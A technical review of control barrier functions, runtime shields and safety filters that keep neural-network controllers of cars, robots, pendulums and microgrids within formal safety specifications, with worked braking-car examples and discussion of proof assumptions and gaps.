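# Verified barrier functions for keeping learned controllers within their safety specifications at runtime

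## Safe states, invariant sets and barrier functions

A barrier function is a formula that takes the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and returns a number. The number is zero or negative throughout a region that the system never leaves, and positive in every state where the system would do damage. Control engineers use barrier functions to prove that a system will stay safe for as long as it runs.

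Barrier functions are now also used when neural networks steer these machines. A network that has learned to drive or fly by trial and error often performs well, but it is hard to prove anything about what it will do over an unlimited time. Engineers can leave the network unchanged and place a small program, called a shield, between it and the machine. Before each action takes effect, the shield computes the state the action would lead to, evaluates the barrier function there, and substitutes a safe action if the result is positive.

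### The control loop and its specification

A digital controller works in a loop. At regular intervals, say ten times a second, sensors measure the state of the system, meaning the positions, speeds, angles and other numbers that affect what happens next. The controller maps that state to an action, such as a braking force or a motor torque. The system moves under that action for one time step, then the loop repeats.

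The dynamics model is the set of equations that determine which states can follow a given state and action. In continuous time it is ds/dt = f(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. In discrete time it is s′ = F(s, a), where s′ is the state at the next measurement. When wind or friction is uncertain, the model gives a set of possible next states, and a proof has to cover all of them.

A learned controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a function from states to actions that is learned through training. It is usually a neural network, and the training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the network outputs actions, receives a numerical reward, and has its weights adjusted to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

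The specification consists of a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. A system meets it if no run that begins in an initial state ever reaches an unsafe one. Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning a requirement only that bad things never happen. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the specification, so the learned controller is still responsible for reaching the destination.

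Good test runs are weak evidence for such a property. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on its pivot. They then set tighter limits on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity than those used in training. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. At that rate, a tester who stopped after twenty runs would have had about a 43 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

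More runs would make that mistake less likely but could not rule it out. The starting states form a continuum, of which any test campaign covers only a few points, and a run of 5,000 steps does not show what happens at step 5,001. Even a small constant chance of failure per hour makes failure almost certain if the machine runs long enough. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, concludes that simulation can never verify such a system exactly and may miss bad behaviour altogether. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. No realistic number of test flights could establish a probability that low.

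### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A safeguard that blocks an action only when the predicted next state is unsafe acts too late for a system with momentum. One example is a car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The unsafe states are those with d < 0, where the front of the car would be inside the wall.

At d = 20 m and v = 15 m/s, no action the car could take would make it hit the wall within the next tenth of a second. But stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which is 22.5 m at 15 m/s, so a collision is already certain. Even if the car brakes fully now, it reaches the wall two seconds later at 5 m/s. If the car held its speed instead, a one-step check would not block an action until the car was about 1.5 m from the wall.

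Looking ten steps ahead still fails at higher speeds, where the car needs more than ten steps to stop. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe such states as apparently safe but "doomed by the dynamics of the system". Whether a state is doomed can also depend on a robot's orientation, the limits of its motors and the movement of the obstacles (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

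*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, a 2012 work on proving properties of programs that control physical motion, proves that a car at position x, braking with constant b, stays before a stoplight at position m if and only if v² ≤ 2b(m − x). With b = 5 and the wall in place of the light, the condition becomes v²/10 ≤ d. Checking this inequality once, using the measured speed and distance, determines whether the braking car will stay short of the wall for all the remaining steps.

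### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

If a controller always brakes fully, the states with v²/10 ≤ d form an invariant set, which means the system never leaves the set once it is inside. If an invariant set contains every initial state and no unsafe state, the controller will always meet the specification. The states that a system can reach make up the smallest invariant set containing the initial states, but computing them exactly is often impractical or impossible. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015) point out in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that a larger invariant set with a simpler description proves safety just as well, provided it contains no unsafe states.

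A barrier function B describes such a set by its sign. For the car it is

B = v²/10 − d,

the number of metres by which the stopping distance exceeds the distance available. At d = 20 and v = 15 it equals +2.5. Some authors use the opposite sign and write h ≥ 0 for the inside, with h = −B.

A barrier certificate is a barrier function together with a proof that it meets three conditions for a given controller and dynamics model:

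- Initial states: B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- Separation: B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- No exit: if B(s) ≤ 0, and s′ can follow s under the controller, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

A short induction shows that these conditions suffice for safety. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states of any run. The run begins in an initial state, so B(s₀) ≤ 0. If B(sₖ) ≤ 0 at some step k, then B(sₖ₊₁) ≤ 0 by the no-exit condition. Hence B is at most zero at every step, and since B is positive at every unsafe state, no sₖ is unsafe. The proof holds for runs of any length and doesn't require computing the run.

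The car passes all three. Let the initial states be those with a speed of at most 10 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m, so that B is −10 or lower. In an unsafe state d is negative, which makes B positive whatever the speed. For the no-exit condition, let the controller brake fully for a time t. The speed falls to v − 5t while the car covers vt − 2.5t² metres, so the new value is

(v − 5t)²/10 − (d − vt + 2.5t²) = v²/10 − d.

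All the terms containing t cancel, so full braking leaves B, the car's margin, unchanged. The same holds if the car comes to rest partway through the step.

Researchers often prove a stronger condition than no-exit, that B never increases on any transition, B(s′) ≤ B(s), even deep inside the invariant set. Zhu and colleagues use this form. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use a more flexible condition, B(s′) ≤ λB(s), for every state s that is not itself unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 restores the rule that B never increases. With λ = 0.9, a system at B = −10 may rise to −9 in one step and to −8.1 in the next, so it can approach the boundary but never cross it. With λ = 0, the system may move anywhere inside the set in one step, but from a state outside the set that is not yet unsafe, it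 must return in the next step.

The stronger rule excludes much harmless behaviour. For example, a driver who speeds up half a kilometre from the wall raises B but leaves it far below zero, which violates the rule without creating any danger. The rule is computationally attractive because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, so standard optimisation software can search for a polynomial B directly.

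### The continuous-time form

The conditions above apply at the moments of measurement, whereas the older theory treats time as continuous. That theory is based on a 1942 paper in German by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo showed that a set is invariant if and only if the system's motion never points outwards at the set's boundary. Mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970 and, in the view of Ames and colleagues, again when barrier certificates appeared in the 2000s.

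*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced barrier certificates in their present role of verifying safety. Prajna had used them the year before to test whether a model fits its data. The 2004 paper keeps the conditions on initial and unsafe states but replaces the no-exit condition with the requirement that dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, for every disturbance the model allows. The reasoning is that B must pass through zero to go from negative to positive along a continuous motion, and at zero B is not rising.

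As stated, this boundary condition can hold even when the system reaches an unsafe state. For example, let a point move along a line at constant speed 1 from x = −1, let every x ≥ 1 be unsafe, and take B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where the slope of x³ is also zero, so dB/dt = 0 and the condition holds. The point still passes through x = 0 and reaches x = 1 two seconds after it started. Ghorbal and colleagues discuss this kind of failure, which arises where the function's gradient is zero, because its rate of change there is zero however the system moves.

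Several conditions close this gap. Prajna's 2005 thesis requires dB/dt to be strictly negative wherever B = 0. Ames and colleagues keep the original inequality but also require that the gradient of B not vanish on the boundary. Requiring that B never increase anywhere also works, because B then cannot go from negative to positive. For the car, dB/dt = v(1 + a/5), where a is the acceleration. This is exactly zero under full braking, so the car fails Prajna's condition but satisfies the other two.

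Prajna and Jadbabaie illustrated the method on a two-variable system with a parameter known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. They found a degree-four polynomial in the state that separates every run from the unsafe region. Computing the reachable states up to some finite time could not have settled exactly whether the system is safe, because the initial region contains an equilibrium and states close to it can take arbitrarily long to move away. Another of their examples suggests how restrictive the stronger rule can be. The task was to prove that one variable of a switching system never exceeds 5 in magnitude under disturbances of up to 1. A first certificate of the never-increasing kind covered disturbances only up to 0.005. They then relaxed the condition in stages and covered the full range.

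### From certificate to shield

A car has to do more than brake, so a certificate for full braking is useful mainly when the braking controller serves as a backup for a learned one. Cano and colleagues define a shield as a runtime mechanism that restricts or corrects a controller's actions to enforce a specification. A shield based on a barrier function B receives the measured state and the action that the learned controller proposes. Its monitor uses the dynamics model to compute the next state, or all possible next states if there are disturbances, and evaluates B there. If every value is at most zero, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it replaces the action with the backup controller's for that step, and each replacement counts as one intervention.

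Suppose the car is at d = 20 m with v = 13.8 m/s, and the time step is 0.1 s. The stopping distance is 19.04 m, so B is about −0.96 and the car has just under a metre to spare. The outcome depends on the action:

| Proposed acceleration | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance after 0.1 s | B after 0.1 s | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 14.0 m/s | 18.61 m | +0.99 | refuses |
| 0 (coasting) | 13.8 m/s | 18.62 m | +0.42 | refuses |
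| −2 m/s² | 13.6 m/s | 18.63 m | −0.13 | accepts |
| −5 m/s² (full braking) | 13.3 m/s | 18.65 m | −0.96 | accepts |

If the car accelerated at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it would still be more than 18 metres from the wall, but even full braking from there would end in a collision at about 3 m/s. The shield therefore blocks the action and brakes. Braking at 2 m/s² is acceptable for this step, although it uses up most of the margin.

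All four rows follow from one formula. Over a step, B changes by (1 + a/5) times the distance the car covers. Since that distance only grows during the step, B never reverses direction, so if it is at most zero at both ends of the step, it is at most zero throughout. For the car, checking B at each measurement therefore also covers the time between measurements. Other systems need a separate argument for those intervals, because the induction covers only the moments of measurement.

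For the car, B ≤ 0 holds exactly in the states from which some controller could still avoid the wall, because no action slows the car faster than full braking. The shield therefore never replaces an action unnecessarily. For most systems, the region that designers can prove safe is smaller than the largest possible one, so the shield also replaces some harmless actions. Reachability analysis, a numerical method that Derajić uses, can compute a function whose sign marks the largest region under the model, but it takes too much computation to repeat whenever a robot encounters new surroundings. The car's B is also a control barrier function, since from every state where B ≤ 0, some permitted action keeps the car in that region, whichever controller is in use.

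Engineers combined untrusted controllers with trusted ones before neural networks became the reason to do so. In the Simplex architecture, the system switches from an unverified "advanced" controller to a provably safe baseline when a violation is imminent. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use barrier certificates to decide when to switch. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses a theorem prover to develop nearly the same shield as the braking car's. Its safety controller lets an ordinary driving controller act while the distance ahead is large enough for one more cycle. In one simulated run, the safety controller takes over after 4.15 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s².

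The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system, which monitors the flight and keeps a recovery manoeuvre ready, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Like a shield around a neural network, the system needed no model of the controller it overrode.

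The car's certificate proves that the backup controller is safe, and it remains valid even if the network would drive into the wall. A proof that the learned controller is safe would show that the network, acting alone, never reaches an unsafe state from any initial state. Zhu and colleagues built their backup to imitate the network, but they still warn that the backup's proof does not apply to the network, which may behave in ways that the simpler program fails to capture.

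One more induction proves that the shielded combination is safe. Suppose the current state has B ≤ 0. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the next state has B ≤ 0 because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup acts, and its certificate guarantees that the next state has B ≤ 0. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, write the combined controller as a single if-then-else rule and observe that it is safe whichever branch runs, without any verification of the network. The network can even change between steps. The proof does require the system to start inside the region. If it starts at d = 20 and v = 15, braking reduces the speed of impact but cannot prevent the system from hitting the wall.

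### What every such proof assumes

This reasoning applies to a real car only if the dynamics model matches the car. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the state with d = 20 and v = 13.8 is no longer safe. Stopping takes 23.8 m, so the car hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s even though the shield behaves exactly as proved. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

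The model also includes the method used to compute each time step. Zhu and colleagues compute the next state by Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step, and they acknowledge that it can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear systems. For the braking car, Euler's method ignores the slowing within each step, so B appears to rise by 0.025 m every tenth of a second under full braking, and a safe controller fails the no-exit condition. For an accelerating car, the method instead understates the distance covered.

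The usual remedy is to prove safety for every model within stated error bounds, though the proof still assumes that those bounds are correct. A designer who can rely on only 4 m/s² of braking can use B = v²/8 − d. The proof then holds on the wet road, but the shield intervenes earlier on a dry one.

The measured state must also be accurate. If the monitor computes a margin of 0.96 m from a range sensor that reads one metre too long, the car is outside the invariant set even though the computed value is inside it. Delay has the same effect. At 13.8 m/s, a reading that is a tenth of a second old overstates the distance by 1.38 m. Designers can allow for known errors by adding them to B, but this again leads to earlier interventions.

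The specification has to list everything the system must avoid. A certificate that the system will avoid a wall doesn't guarantee that it will avoid an obstacle somebody later puts in front of that wall. Lv and colleagues start from the problem that a new unsafe region can invalidate a certificate that was correct at deployment.

A formally correct proof can miss this kind of mistake. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents a car controller that ensures only that the car will not have passed an obstacle by the end of the current cycle, which is the one-step check that fails at 20 metres. The controller can still be proved safe because the model of the surroundings discards every case in which the obstacle is closer than the braking distance. In the model, the obstacle therefore moves out of the way whenever the car comes too near.

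## Filters that change the learned controller's action as little as possible

The shield described so far either lets the learned controller's action through or discards it. For the car, discarding it means full braking, even where slightly gentler braking would be safe. A safety filter instead computes, at every step, the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies a safety condition. It does this by solving a small optimisation problem, which both checks the proposed action and produces a safe one, so the filter needs no separate backup controller. But the designer has to prove that an action satisfying the condition exists in every state, whichever controller is used.

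### How fast the barrier function may rise

A differentiable function B is a control barrier function if there is a positive constant α for which, in every state, some action within the limits of the actuators (the brakes, motors or valves) gives

dB/dt ≤ −αB.

An action is permitted in a state if it lies within those limits and satisfies this inequality. Inside the safe region B is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and B may rise, but no faster than α times the remaining margin. On the boundary B may not rise, and outside the region B must fall. Many papers replace αB with a more general increasing function of B that is zero when B is zero.

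*Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) gives a short proof that this condition keeps the system inside. If B were positive at some moment, there would be a last earlier moment when it was zero. B would be positive between the two moments, so the inequality would make dB/dt negative there. B would then have been falling from zero and could not be positive, which is a contradiction. The proof uses the inequality outside the region as well as inside, so it does not need the gradient condition that repaired the older boundary test. It assumes that the filtered action varies smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a single solution.

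The inequality also limits how quickly the margin −B can shrink. After a time t, at least a fraction e^(−αt) of it remains. With α = 1 per second, a car with a margin of 0.96 m still has at least 0.35 m one second later.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. For the braking car, B = v²/10 − d and dB/dt = v(1 + a/5), so B rises at 13.8 m/s when the car coasts at that speed. The filter allows coasting only while α times the margin is at least 13.8 m/s.

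| α (per second) | Distance at which coasting at 13.8 m/s stops being permitted | Strongest acceleration permitted at d = 20 m | λ for a 0.1 s step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 157 m | −4.97 m/s² | 0.99 |
| 1 | 32.8 m | −4.65 m/s² | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20.4 m | −1.54 m/s² | 0 |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. The last column links the condition to its discrete-time form, B(s′) ≤ λB(s), where λ = 1 − αΔt and Δt is the time step.

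Engineers usually set α by hand. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, argue that a fixed value is often a poor match for the learned controller and makes the filtered controller too cautious. They multiply α by the output of a second neural network, which they train together with the controller. The permitted rate can then vary from state to state, but it remains zero on the boundary, so the invariance proof still holds.

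### The nearest permitted action

Many mechanical systems obey equations that are linear in the action, because forces and torques enter Newton's second law linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a.

Here f describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and g describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = ∇B·f(s) + (∇B·g(s))a.

Once the sensors measure the state, everything in this expression except a is known. The safety condition therefore becomes a linear inequality in a, c·a ≤ b, with c = ∇B·g and b = −αB − ∇B·f. It is linear in a however complicated B is, even if B is a neural network.

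The filter takes the proposed action a_p and solves

minimise |a − a_p|² subject to c·a ≤ b and the actuator limits.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has exactly one solution whenever a permitted action exists, and standard software finds it. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, a formula is enough. The permitted actions fill one side of a plane. If a_p lies on that side, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest permitted action is the foot of the perpendicular from a_p to the plane:

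a = a_p − ((c·a_p − b)/|c|²)c.

For the car, c = v/5 and b = −αB − v. At d = 20 m and v = 13.8 m/s, with α = 1, c is 2.76 and b is −12.84. If the learned controller proposes +2 m/s², then c·a_p is 5.52, which exceeds b by 18.36. Dividing this excess by c gives a correction of 6.65 m/s², so the filter returns about −4.65 m/s², whereas the switching shield would have braked at −5 m/s².

The size of the change depends on α. With α = 1, the car may use only about a tenth of its margin in a tenth of a second, so the same filter also turns a proposed −2 m/s², which the switching shield accepted, into −4.65 m/s². With α = 10, the filter would return −1.54 m/s² for the proposed +2 m/s². That change is much smaller, but it leaves almost no margin for the next step.

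With several constraints there is no such simple formula, but a filter can still work without a quadratic program. Zhao and colleagues train a controller whose last layer projects the network's raw output onto single constraints and onto combinations of them. The layer then discards every result that violates any constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. On a simulated point robot, this controller satisfied every constraint at a lower cost than a quadratic program with fixed α, and ran faster. The method assumes a valid control barrier function is already available.

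### When the actuators are too weak

The definition requires a permitted action in every state, but designers can easily choose a function that leaves some states without one. Suppose a designer believes the car can brake at 8 m/s² and uses B = v²/16 − d, while the real limit is 5 m/s². At d = 20 m and v = 13.8 m/s, the margin according to this function is 8.1 m, and with α = 1 the filter requires braking at only 3.3 m/s². The car can brake that hard, so the quadratic program has a solution. Three tenths of a second later a collision is certain, although the required braking is still only about 4 m/s². The program runs out of permitted actions only after the collision has become certain.

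The remedy is to construct B with the real limits and prove that a permitted action exists everywhere in the region. The original B meets this condition because full braking leaves its value unchanged.

Engineers who lack such a proof need a rule for states with no permitted action. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) add a slack variable ε to the discrete-time condition, which becomes B(s′) ≤ λB(s) + ε, and give it a very large penalty, for example 10¹². The program then always has a solution, and ε is zero whenever the actuators can satisfy the original condition. If the shortfall never exceeds ε, the system stays in the larger set where B ≤ ε/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, a shortfall of 5 cm per step could take the car half a metre beyond the intended boundary. This is acceptable only if the larger set still excludes every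 unsafe state.

### When the action works only through higher derivatives

The most direct description of the danger for the car would be B = −d. The rate of change of B is v, so the acceleration does not appear in it. Braking changes the distance only by changing the speed, so at any given instant the controller's action cannot affect whether v ≤ αd holds. In control theory, B has relative degree two, meaning that it must be differentiated twice before the action appears.

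The standard remedy, the high-order control barrier function, applies the condition twice. First define C = dB/dt + α₁B, which for the car is v − α₁d. If C stays at or below zero, then B satisfies its own condition. Next, require dC/dt ≤ −α₂C, which does contain the acceleration:

a ≤ −(α₁ + α₂)v + α₁α₂d.

This recipe does not account for the car's braking limit. With both constants equal to 1, at d = 20 and v = 13.8, both B and C are negative, yet the filter requires a braking rate of 7.6 m/s². To keep the required braking within 5 m/s² at speeds up to 13.8 m/s, α₁ can be at most 0.36. This limits the car to about 7.2 m/s at 20 m from the wall, where the stopping-distance function would allow 14.1 m/s.

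Kamaldar found a related failure in a simulated inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 20 newton-metres. The barrier function depended only on the angle and reached its minimum almost exactly at the upright position. Its slope is zero there, so the torque has no effect on the function's second time derivative. Of the 25,036 grid points where both functions had the safe sign, there were 1,797 where no torque within the limit could satisfy the second-order condition, all near the upright position at high angular speed.

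Cano and colleagues avoid choosing α₁ and α₂ by dividing the possible positions into a finite grid and computing the shield in advance. Their specifications can limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as well as position. They compute these derivatives from differences between successive positions, so a limit on the k-th derivative becomes a rule about k + 1 consecutive positions. For every possible history, the algorithm first finds the actions after which every possible next position obeys the rule. It marks histories with no such action as lost, removes every action that could lead to them, and repeats until nothing changes. This process also marks histories in which a car is moving too fast to stop in time within its acceleration limit, so no one has to derive a stopping-distance formula.

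The resulting shield forbids an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. It stores the last k positions, since the candidate next position supplies the remaining one, and Cano and colleagues prove that no shield can work with fewer. Tracking these histories takes a lot of computation. With 100 positions and a limit on jerk, there are a million histories of length three. When the specification has limits of several orders, the algorithm can reduce this work by solving for the speed limit first and leaving out histories that break it when solving for the acceleration limit. The guarantee applies to the grid model, so the designer still has to show that the grid represents the continuous system faithfully.

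### Several barrier functions at once

A machine usually has more than one thing to avoid. The filter adds one linear inequality for each barrier function, and these inequalities can conflict. If a car needs to brake at 4.65 m/s² because of a wall, but at no more than 3 m/s² because of a lorry close behind, it has no permitted action, even if each barrier function is valid by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore have to assume that every state has an action that satisfies all the conditions. A designer who cannot prove this has to shrink the safe region until it holds, for example by making the car slow down earlier when a lorry is following.

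Sometimes a machine needs to satisfy only one of several conditions. For example, a robot is outside a square obstacle if it is on the outer side of at least one edge, so the safe region is the union of four regions, one for each edge. Some earlier filters enforced several constraints at once where such regions meet, which can leave a robot stuck. In *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, Jiang and Clark (2026) instead enforce one barrier function at a time and switch between them.

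The proof would fail if the filter switched between barrier functions infinitely often in a finite time. Jiang and Clark prevent this with two thresholds. In the simpler of their two strategies, the filter switches away from a barrier function when its margin falls to a low threshold, and switches only to one whose margin is at or above a higher threshold. Because the state moves at a limited speed, the margin takes some minimum time to fall from the higher threshold to the lower, so at least that much time passes between switches. The proof also requires that some action strictly satisfy the current barrier function's condition, which makes the quadratic program's solution vary continuously with the state until the next switch.

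The tests used a point robot and a square obstacle. From the same starting position, the robot got stuck with a filter that merged the four functions into one and with a filter that enforced several at once, but it reached the goal with the switching filter. Verifying the simpler strategy took 0.16 seconds, compared with 197 seconds for a single fourth-degree polynomial that covered a smaller safe region. The other strategy, which switches when the current constraint is close to having no solution, is more flexible because only one of the overlapping barrier functions needs a permitted action at each point. However, its verification must cover every combination of overlapping regions. For three discs in a two-variable system, this took 76 seconds when the discs overlapped little and 463 seconds when they overlapped heavily. The simpler strategy took about 1.1 seconds in both cases.

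### Filtering a network while it learns

Reinforcement learning involves trying actions whose results are not yet known, so a filter is particularly useful during training. Cheng and colleagues presented their 2019 system as the first to combine control barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning. Their filter uses a rough model of the dynamics and estimates the model's error from recent measurements with a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The constraint allows for an error of several standard deviations in the unfavourable direction, so the filter becomes less restrictive as more data reduce the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues restrict B to linear functions of the state, which keeps the discrete-time condition linear in the action.

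Cheng and colleagues also changed how the network learns. If the filter steers a car around an obstacle the network would have hit, an ordinary algorithm keeps adjusting the action the network proposed. Their method adds the filter's past corrections to the network's output, so learning continues from what the system actually did. A second network approximates the sum of those corrections, so every earlier version of the controller need not be stored.

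In the first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, while the filter's model overstated its mass and length by 40 per cent. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe range during training with either of two standard learning algorithms, although both violated the limit severely without it. At first the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the range, but by the end of training it made no corrections. In the second test, the controller drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours. It never violated this limit with the filter, whereas almost every run without the filter included collisions, even late in training.

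The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it holds only with the probability that the error bounds are correct under the Gaussian process model, which is 95 per cent for bounds of two standard deviations. It also assumes a valid safe region, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, ask whether a network can learn to do without the filter. During training they apply the one-constraint formula to every action. They also subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the violation of the condition and with the size of the filter's correction. They compared this combination with simpler ones on a task in which a point robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, using 1,000 random test layouts:

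| Training method | Filter during the test | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and penalty | No | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | No | 91.9% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |

The network trained with a filter but no penalty did worse on its own than one that had never had a filter. A likely reason is that the filter had corrected its mistakes before they reduced its reward. Engineers who train this way therefore have to keep the filter running afterwards. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence, but the combination did only slightly better than the penalty alone. The gap widened when random disturbances were added to the robot's motion, with the combination at 91.7 per cent and the penalty alone at 87.6 per cent.

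Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, and ran it without a filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter unreliable. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, while a robot trained without the method caught its feet on them. The researchers conclude that the policy has internalised the safety constraints, but the failure rate in the navigation task rises from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent when the filter is off. Training a network to behave safely does not prove that it always will, so a system that must meet its specification in every run still needs the filter.

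*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) addresses another weakness, which is that a condition on the immediate rate of change can miss a fall that develops over many steps. Its method trains a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for a fixed number of future steps, and uses that prediction to filter actions. Such a filter can help when nobody can write down a valid B for a walking robot, but errors in the learned prediction directly affect the filter.

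### Between one measurement and the next

The proof that dB/dt ≤ −αB keeps a system safe requires the inequality to hold at every instant. A digital filter enforces it only when it takes a measurement, then holds the action constant until the next one. With a large α, the system can become unsafe between measurements. For the car at d = 20 and v = 13.8, a filter with α = 20 per second allows an acceleration of 1.93 m/s², which satisfies the inequality at that instant. If the car holds that acceleration for a tenth of a second, B rises from −0.96 to +0.97 and a collision is certain.

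Yang and colleagues bound this error for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. If αΔt is at most 1, which rules out the example just given, then after k steps

B(sₖ) ≤ (1 − αΔt)ᵏB(s₀) + μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating B as a straight line over one step. The last term shrinks to zero with the step length, but for any real step length it can be positive, so B can end up slightly above zero. A designer can compensate by moving the boundary inwards by that amount.

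Even then, the bound holds only at the moments of measurement. A robot moving at 5 m/s with a time step of 0.1 s travels half a metre between measurements, and could pass through a pole 20 cm thick with both measured positions outside it. A proof has to cover the whole step to rule this out.

Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, set out to do so in Barrier-based Simplex, a 2022 variant of the Simplex architecture with its safe baseline controller. An earlier design computed the set of states reachable within one step each time it made a decision. Damare and colleagues replace that expensive computation with a polynomial. Let η be the length of the step, and let B₁, B₂, … be the successive time derivatives of B at the current state under the proposed action. Taylor's theorem gives the estimate

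B̂ = B + B₁η + B₂η²/2! + … + Bₙηⁿ/n!

for the value at the end of the step. The error is at most E = Mηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!, where M is the largest size that the next derivative can have anywhere in a box of admissible states.

This error bound holds only while the state stays in the box. Damare and colleagues therefore compute how far each variable can move in one step and shrink the box by that amount on every side. A system that starts a step in the smaller box cannot leave the larger one before the step ends. The baseline controller takes over if B̂ + E ≥ 0 or if the current state is outside the smaller box.

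For the car with a proposed acceleration of −2 m/s² and n = 1, B₁ is 8.28, so B̂ = −0.956 + 0.828 = −0.128. The second derivative is a(1 + a/5) = −1.2, which gives E = 0.006. B̂ + E is therefore −0.122, and the learned controller remains in control.

The proof has a gap when n is larger than 1, and Damare and colleagues used n = 4. The rule evaluates the estimate at the end of the step, but the proof treats the result as a bound for every moment within the step, without justification. A higher-order polynomial could rise above zero and fall again before the step ends. When n = 1, the estimate is a straight line in time and the possible error grows with the square of the elapsed time, so a safe start and a safe end guarantee safety in between. For larger n, the monitor could close the gap by checking the largest value of the polynomial over the whole step, which would take a modest amount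 of extra computation.

The design was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The specification required the solar unit's voltage to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts, and the system chose a new action every 3.2 milliseconds. The baseline was a conventional voltage controller with a polynomial barrier certificate of 92 terms. The learned controller was a neural network with four hidden layers, trained by reinforcement learning.

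One test measured how cautious the switching rule was by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage crossed the limit after 130.2. The rule therefore shortened the learned controller's time in control by only about three steps, or 9 milliseconds.

The neural network brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the baseline, and triggered no switch in 100 ordinary runs. Damare and colleagues then searched for starting states that would make it fail, and found five among 100,000. In all five, the network violated the voltage limit when run alone, but the switching rule prevented the violation. The baseline typically kept control for 8 to 18 steps, depending on how much margin the system required before it handed control back. Retraining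 the network during those periods removed all five failures when the required margin was large enough. These runs are evidence that the rule works in practice, but they don't fill the gap in its proof.

### A fast filter without a proof of invariance

A filter also has to finish its calculation before the next action is due, often on a cheap processor. When B is a neural network, the main work is computing B and its derivatives along f and g. Kamaldar wrote a compiler that turns a trained network into code for this task using dual numbers, which have the form x + yε with ε² = 0. For the car, replacing v with v + aε and d with d − vε in v²/10 − d gives

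B + v(1 + a/5)ε,

so a single evaluation returns both B and dB/dt, with no approximation apart from rounding.

On a small microcontroller, the slowest complete filter step took 522 microseconds, about 13 per cent of the time available to a controller that acts 250 times a second. Ordinary backpropagation, carefully compiled, was faster than the new dual-number code in all three main experiments, but the dual-number code used less memory. For a network with eight hidden layers, it needed 552 bytes of working memory, compared with 1,368 for backpropagation.

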